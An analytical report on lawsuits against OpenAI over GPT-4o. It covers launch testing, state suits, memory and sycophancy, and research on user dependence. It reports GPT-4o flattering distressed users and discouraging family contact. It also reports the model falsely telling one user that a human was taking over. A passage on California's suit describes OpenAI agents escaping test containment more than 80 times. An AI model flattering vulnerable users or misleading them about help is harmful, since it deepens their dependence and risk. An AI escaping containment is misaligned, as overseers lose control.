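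Also in April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework to say that it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. Critics saw this as permission to follow the least careful company. The provision shows OpenAI treating competitors' conduct as a reason to change its safety rules, but OpenAI wrote it eleven months after GPT-4o's launch, and it covers safeguards for high-risk models, whereas OpenAI had rated GPT-4o medium risk. The same revision removed persuasion, the category closest to the harms in Bergman's cases, from the risks that the Preparedness team tracks.

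### Do the states have new evidence?

Florida's account of the launch adds almost nothing to the private suits. Its lawyers repeat the allegation that OpenAI moved the date to beat Google, "making proper safety testing impossible", which closely follows the wording in Raine. They cite a Futurism summary of the Post's article for the remark about the after-party, and no separate source for the allegation that Altman personally overruled safety staff.

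The Florida Attorney General also says the Preparedness Framework required evaluation by highly qualified experts and outside auditors "for high-risk systems". As worded, that requirement wouldn't have applied to a model rated medium. It would matter only if the safety researcher who later thought GPT-4o's persuasion risk was high was right.

Florida's lawyers allege that in December 2022 Altman assured the board that a safety panel had approved features of GPT-4 when it had not approved all of them. They also allege that in 2023 he wrongly said OpenAI's lawyers had excused a new model from safety review. The second episode sounds very much like the one Mira Murati described under oath. If it is the same one, her testimony concerns a model older than GPT-4o. Florida's lawyers rely mostly on the New Yorker's reporting for both allegations, which they would still have to prove in court.

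Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026. Bernard and Hendrix found that the states use the same lawyers and that their complaints contain long identical passages, so the eight suits count as one account of OpenAI's conduct. The states allege that the company went from one release to the next with too little safety testing. Bernard and Hendrix trace this allegation to whistleblowers and other insiders, and describe no newly disclosed record of GPT-4o's tests. The more recent evidence they describe concerns AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, which broke out of OpenAI's test environments in 2026.

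The states may not need new evidence about May 2024, because their main claim, unlike Bergman's, is that OpenAI deceived consumers. Arkansas, for example, alleges that the company called ChatGPT safe while it knew of serious risks, and wants $10,000 for each violation, according to Stan (2026), in *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety*. Evidence that testing was rushed would help to show that the assurances were unfounded, and the states would not have to prove that longer testing would have saved a particular user.

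OpenAI responded that it had "industry-leading age-specific protections", would keep adding safeguards, and wanted rules for the whole industry, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). This response defends today's ChatGPT but does not address the testing of GPT-4o.

California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over a different failure. In the introduction to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state's lawyers accuse OpenAI of testing dangerous agents without proper containment, which led to an attack in July on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They don't mention GPT-4o there. Their new evidence is OpenAI's admission to the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. They blame a culture that puts growth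 and speed ahead of safety. Leike made a similar criticism, but events in 2026 can't show how OpenAI handled GPT-4o's tests two years earlier.

State investigators might still find the evidence Bergman needs. By June 2026, a coalition of attorneys general had asked OpenAI for information on a wide range of topics, and OpenAI said it was cooperating, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026). The California Attorney General complains that OpenAI answered subpoenas about the agent incidents with mostly public material and redacted messages. If other states get more from OpenAI, they could obtain the original schedule for GPT-4o's tests before the private plaintiffs do.

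### What a pattern can prove

OpenAI can fairly object that a pattern of rushing doesn't prove it rushed a particular launch. California's rules of evidence partly support that objection. A plaintiff generally can't use a defendant's past conduct just to argue that it behaved the same way again, but can use it to show motive, knowledge or a plan. Leike's email might be admitted as evidence of motive. The Financial Times report would be harder to use because it describes later models.

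OpenAI can also say that it has improved, since it now publishes test results for emotional reliance and mental health, which it did not do for GPT-4o. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), it announced agreements with four outside organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, to assess its work from inside the company. They can publish their findings independently, although OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask for delays. These improvements are real, but they came too late for Bergman's clients. His lawyers might cite the newer tests to show what OpenAI could have done earlier. Under California law, they can use later safety improvements to support strict liability claims, but not to prove negligence.

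New state laws will make it harder to keep a test schedule private. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish their safety frameworks, along with a summary of their catastrophic-risk assessments with each new model the law covers. For those models, OpenAI could no longer wait almost three months to publish its assessments, as it did with GPT-4o. New York's RAISE Act will require published frameworks from January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). All three laws mainly address catastrophic risks, so a company could probably comply without testing a chatbot for emotional reliance.

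## Did memory and humanlike empathy deepen users' dependence?

Memory and humanlike empathy probably deepened some users' dependence. OpenAI has admitted that memory makes sycophancy worse in some cases, and experiments show that people trust a flattering chatbot more and want to use it again. But no published study appears to have isolated the effect of memory, or shown that GPT-4o caused a particular delusion or death. Judging by the dates, OpenAI's changes in spring 2025 are a more likely cause of most of the injuries than the model it launched in May 2024.

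### How the features are supposed to work together

Bergman and his co-counsel argue that ChatGPT's memory and humanlike empathy reinforce each other. In their account, ChatGPT stores personal details and uses them later, so its replies seem to come from someone who knows the user. Phrases such as "I understand" and "I'm here for you" encourage the user to confide more, which gives ChatGPT more to store. It then affirms what the user has confided, including beliefs that a friend would question, and ends with a question or an offer that keeps the conversation going. In the *Amended Complaint* (2026) they filed for Zane Shamblin's parents, the Lanier Law Firm and Bergman's firm say the combined effect is "to replace human relationships with an artificial confidant".

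Shamblin began using ChatGPT in October 2023 for computer science coursework. When he asked it how it was going that November, it replied that it was "just a computer program" without feelings. A year later, when he wanted ideas for Halloween cocktails, it answered, "ohh tryna get spooky with it, huh?" His parents' lawyers say that by then it was saving details about him by default to build intimacy.

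In May 2025 Shamblin wrote to ChatGPT that he felt bad about his body and sent a photograph. ChatGPT praised his physique at length, said it was there for him "always", and asked how he was feeling. When he said the reassurance had helped, it told him it was proud of him. In June he felt guilty about ignoring his mother's birthday, and it replied that he didn't owe anyone his presence. In July, the month he died, he wrote that he was using AI apps from 11 a.m. to 3 a.m. every day.

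The advice about his mother is the most troubling part of this account. The change in tone is weaker evidence, partly because it began before GPT-4o. In late January 2024, ChatGPT was already chatting casually with Shamblin about his tendency to overthink, and it encouraged him to see a therapist. The lawyers acknowledge this shift but say ChatGPT still worked more like a tool than a friend.

Shamblin's own style had changed too. In December 2024 he greeted the chatbot in slang and called it "byte", and it replied in kind. The chatbot may have been copying him. He could also have asked for that tone, because OpenAI had let users set standing instructions for ChatGPT's replies since 2023. The lawyers don't discuss that possibility when they describe the change. Copying a user's style is still a design choice, but it doesn't prove that OpenAI made GPT-4o more intimate than its predecessors.

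### Which features were new?

In its press release, the Social Media Victims Law Center describes memory, humanlike empathy and sycophancy as "not included in earlier versions of ChatGPT". For memory, this is wrong. The dates come from OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024), which the company later updated, OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, and its account of the sycophantic update:

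| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 13, 2024 | OpenAI starts testing memory with a small share of free and paying users |
| April 29, 2024 | Memory reaches all Plus subscribers outside Europe and Korea |
| May 13, 2024 | OpenAI launches GPT-4o |
| September 5, 2024 | Memory reaches free users |
| April 10, 2025 | For Plus and Pro subscribers, ChatGPT starts drawing on all past conversations |
| April 24–25, 2025 | OpenAI releases the sycophantic update |
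| April 28, 2025 | OpenAI begins a full return to the previous version, which takes about a day |
| May–August 2025 | Most of the injuries in Bergman's seven suits occur |
| June 3, 2025 | Free users start getting a lighter version of the expanded memory |

Most Plus subscribers therefore had memory two weeks before GPT-4o was released. OpenAI had introduced prompts to keep talking even earlier, in August 2023, when it added suggested replies and advertised them with the words "Go deeper with a click". The lawyers could more accurately say that OpenAI greatly expanded memory while GPT-4o was its main model.

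Jacob Irwin's history supports that version of the claim. According to his amended complaint, filed by Tech Justice Law Project (2025), he had been a paying subscriber since March 2024, and his use stayed focused on work through March 2025, at 10 to 20 messages a day, even after a difficult breakup in December 2024. By May 2025 he needed inpatient psychiatric care for mania and psychosis. He had used GPT-4o with basic memory for most of a year without apparent harm, which suggests that they were not enough to cause his breakdown. The expanded memory of April 2025 fits the timing better, but a change in what he talked about might too, since he had begun to discuss his theories of faster-than-light travel.

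OpenAI also released five major updates to GPT-4o between May 2024 and May 2025 that focused on personality and helpfulness. So the May 2024 tests, however long they took, did not cover the personality or memory that these users encountered a year later.

According to the Lanier Law Firm, a February 2025 revision of the Model Spec, OpenAI's written rules for ChatGPT, moved suicide and self-harm out of the category of prohibited content and told ChatGPT to create a "supportive, empathetic, and understanding environment". Kindness to someone in distress is easy to defend, and a flat refusal could make a suicidal person feel rejected. The lawyers' stronger objection is that ChatGPT also had to keep the conversation going when it should have ended it.

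They also argue that GPT-4o used memory to personalise replies but ignored accumulated signs of distress. Privacy may be part of the explanation. When OpenAI introduced memory, it said it was steering ChatGPT away from remembering sensitive information, such as health details, unless users asked it to. Under a rule like that, ChatGPT could remember a user's favourite recipes but not that he was depressed.

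### What OpenAI knew in 2024

OpenAI described the risk of dependence in GPT-4o's August 2024 system card, under the heading "Anthropomorphization and Emotional Reliance". During early testing, some users spoke to the model as if they had a bond with it. One said, "This is our last day together." OpenAI thought the humanlike voice might increase the risk. It also thought users might come to need less human company, which could help lonely people but harm healthy relationships.

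OpenAI also wrote in the card that a model that completes tasks while "remembering" key details creates "both a compelling product experience and the potential for over-reliance and dependence". This is close to the plaintiffs' theory, and OpenAI published it about nine months before Brooks's crisis, so the company can't easily argue that nobody could have foreseen the danger.

The passage is weaker evidence about the launch. It came out after May 13 and was mainly about voice, whereas the conversations the lawyers quote from Shamblin's account were in writing. OpenAI also presented dependence as a possibility that needed more study, and had not found that GPT-4o was making people ill.

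### The update that passed its tests

The sycophantic update of April 2025 is the best available evidence on whether longer testing would have helped. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company released a model that validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains its models partly through reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds of answer more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes this change, combined with others, weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

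Before the release, OpenAI ran four kinds of checks:

- Automated tests measured abilities such as mathematics and coding, as well as chat performance and personality. The results generally looked good.
- Safety tests, which could block a release, looked mostly for harm by malicious users, though they also covered questions about suicide and health.
- Expert testers talked to the model. Some said that it "felt" slightly off, but none of them explicitly flagged sycophancy.
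- In a small trial with real users, people seemed to like the new version.

OpenAI's release process had no specific test for sycophancy. The company relied on the good scores despite the experts' unease, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

Nothing in this account suggests that OpenAI ran out of time. With another month, it would probably have collected more good scores, because the tests did not measure the problem and users liked being flattered. The same is probably true of the May 2024 release. OpenAI promised further study of emotional reliance in the system card, but nine months later, in May 2025, it conceded that its research on the subject had not "yet become part of the deployment process". More time might have helped only if expert testers had used it to have long, personal conversations with the model and OpenAI had listened to them.

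OpenAI can't fairly say a suitable test was impossible to build. By 2023, researchers at Anthropic had published methods for measuring sycophancy, such as checking whether a model abandons a correct answer when the user disagrees. Those methods did not measure emotional dependence, but they could have been a starting point for a test that did. This supports the lawyers' criticism of the quality of OpenAI's tests more than their complaint about the rush.

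OpenAI also acknowledged that it had discussed the risks of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while" before the update. This gives some support to the lawsuits' claim of internal warnings, though OpenAI doesn't say whether the discussions began before May 2024. It also acknowledged that memory sometimes makes the effects of sycophancy worse, but said it had no evidence that memory increases sycophancy broadly.

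However, the update does not explain most of the injuries well. OpenAI began to withdraw it on April 28, and Brooks's crisis started in May, after the previous version had returned. Either that version was already too sycophantic for some people, or something else, such as the expanded memory, was the cause.

The review doesn't establish that OpenAI flattered users to lengthen their sessions, which the lawyers also want to show. A thumbs-up records whether someone liked an answer, and people can like a short one. But OpenAI says it also tracked "usage patterns" in its trials with users, so Bergman should ask what it measured and how much those measurements influenced decisions to release a model.

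### What studies can show about cause

The largest experiment on ChatGPT and dependence came out in March 2025, weeks before OpenAI expanded memory. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, researchers at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab describe a 28-day randomised trial with nearly 1,000 people. They assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. Participants reported their loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use.

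People who used ChatGPT the most reported more loneliness and dependence. This fits the plaintiffs' theory, but participants chose how long to use ChatGPT beyond a daily minimum, so lonely people may have used it more. The researchers did randomly assign voice or text and the type of conversation, and those results were mixed. Voice seemed to reduce loneliness and dependence compared with text, but the advantage faded with heavy use. Personal conversations were associated with slightly more loneliness but less dependence than open-ended ones, which doesn't fit well with the idea that confiding in a chatbot makes people dependent on it.

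The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot, and it did not compare ChatGPT with and without memory. It was too small to detect rare, severe harms. OpenAI later estimated that about 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, which is less than one person in a group of 1,000.

There is better causal evidence about sycophancy. The Shamblins' lawyers quote a finding that flattered participants became more convinced they were right and less willing to repair a conflict, and attribute it to "OpenAI's own research". The quotation comes from *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), by Myra Cheng of Stanford and colleagues. The error matters because the lawyers use the attribution to suggest what OpenAI knew. The researchers ran two experiments with 1,604 people, including one in which participants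 discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who got sycophantic answers also trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. The answers were assigned at random, so the flattery caused the difference, but being willing to use a chatbot again is far from losing touch with reality.

GPT-4o may not have been unusually humanlike. *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2025) compared it with Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral Large in multi-turn conversations. All four had similar profiles, with frequent relationship-building behaviour such as validating the user's feelings. This weakens the suggestion that GPT-4o was uniquely seductive, though all the companies could have made the same mistake. Most of the behaviours first appeared only after several turns, so single-prompt tests would have missed them.

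Research from 2026 describes users' attachment well but can't establish what causes it. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), Huiqian Lai analysed 1,482 social media posts from the online campaign to save GPT-4o. Some users treated the model as a particular person. One had named it Rui and felt that no other model could be him. Because these users were upset enough to campaign, their posts don't show how common such feelings were.

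*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of humanlike AI, suggests that the danger grows when people rely on a chatbot intensively or have no other support. The review offers this as conceptual analysis, not experimental proof of what predicts dependence. It also cites an analysis of 582 posts by users of Replika, an older companion chatbot, which found similar emotional dependence, so people could become dependent on a chatbot without GPT-4o.

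OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that in a given week, 0.15 percent of users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, 0.15 percent showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and 0.07 percent showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people in each of the first two groups and 560,000 in the third. The estimates don't show whether ChatGPT caused these problems, since many people would have been in crisis anyway. But they make it hard to argue, at least from October 2025, that users in crisis were too rare to plan for.

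### Illness, misuse and referrals to help

In its answer to the Raine suit, OpenAI's main arguments on causation were that Adam Raine had had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, that he had broken OpenAI's terms by getting around ChatGPT's safeguards, and that the chatbot had repeatedly directed him to seek help. In a memorandum attached to the Superior Court of California's coordination order, the plaintiffs' lawyers said they expected the same defences in all eight original cases.

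Earlier illness is a serious alternative explanation in Shamblin's case. In August 2023, before his first conversation with ChatGPT, he told his parents that he had considered suicide in high school. A doctor prescribed him antidepressants in December 2024. Depression could have made him withdraw from his family and turn to a chatbot, rather than the chatbot causing his depression and withdrawal. He was also using other AI products, so his long days online weren't all due to ChatGPT.

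His parents' lawyers answer that these products do the most harm to people who are already vulnerable, and that OpenAI should have expected such people to use ChatGPT. A defendant generally can't escape liability just because the victim was unusually fragile, but the parents still have to show that ChatGPT made him worse. Brooks has an easier answer, because his lawyers say he had no history of mental illness.

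The misuse argument is weaker in Bergman's cases than in Raine. Brooks asked about mathematics and Hannah Madden about spirituality, which are ordinary uses of a chatbot. Shamblin's lawyers argue that he never had a fair chance to read OpenAI's terms and that the terms are too one-sided to enforce. Raine's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied to the misuse argument that the boy had used ChatGPT in the very way OpenAI had programmed it to act.

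Referrals to help count in OpenAI's favour, but counting them overstates their value. On June 2, 2025, Shamblin told ChatGPT that he had been thinking about suicide for about two months. Over almost four hours, it mentioned a crisis line twice and also assured him that it wouldn't leave. In July it told him that a human was taking over the conversation. When he asked whether it could really hand him over to a person, it said no and that the message appeared automatically. A false promise of help is arguably worse than no promise. A long list of referrals also shows that ChatGPT often detected danger and continued the conversation anyway.

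### GPT-4o's withdrawal

OpenAI first removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. Users protested, and within days OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers. Altman wrote that people's attachment to particular models felt "different and stronger" than attachment to earlier technology, and that suddenly removing models they relied on for their work had been a mistake. He added that ChatGPT should not reinforce the delusions of users in a fragile state.

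OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT again on February 13, 2026, three months after Bergman filed his suits. It said only 0.1 percent of users still chose the model each day, which would be roughly 800,000 people if ChatGPT still had about 800 million users. It also said it had built what users liked about GPT-4o, including its warmth, into newer models. It did not give the lawsuits or users' safety as a reason.
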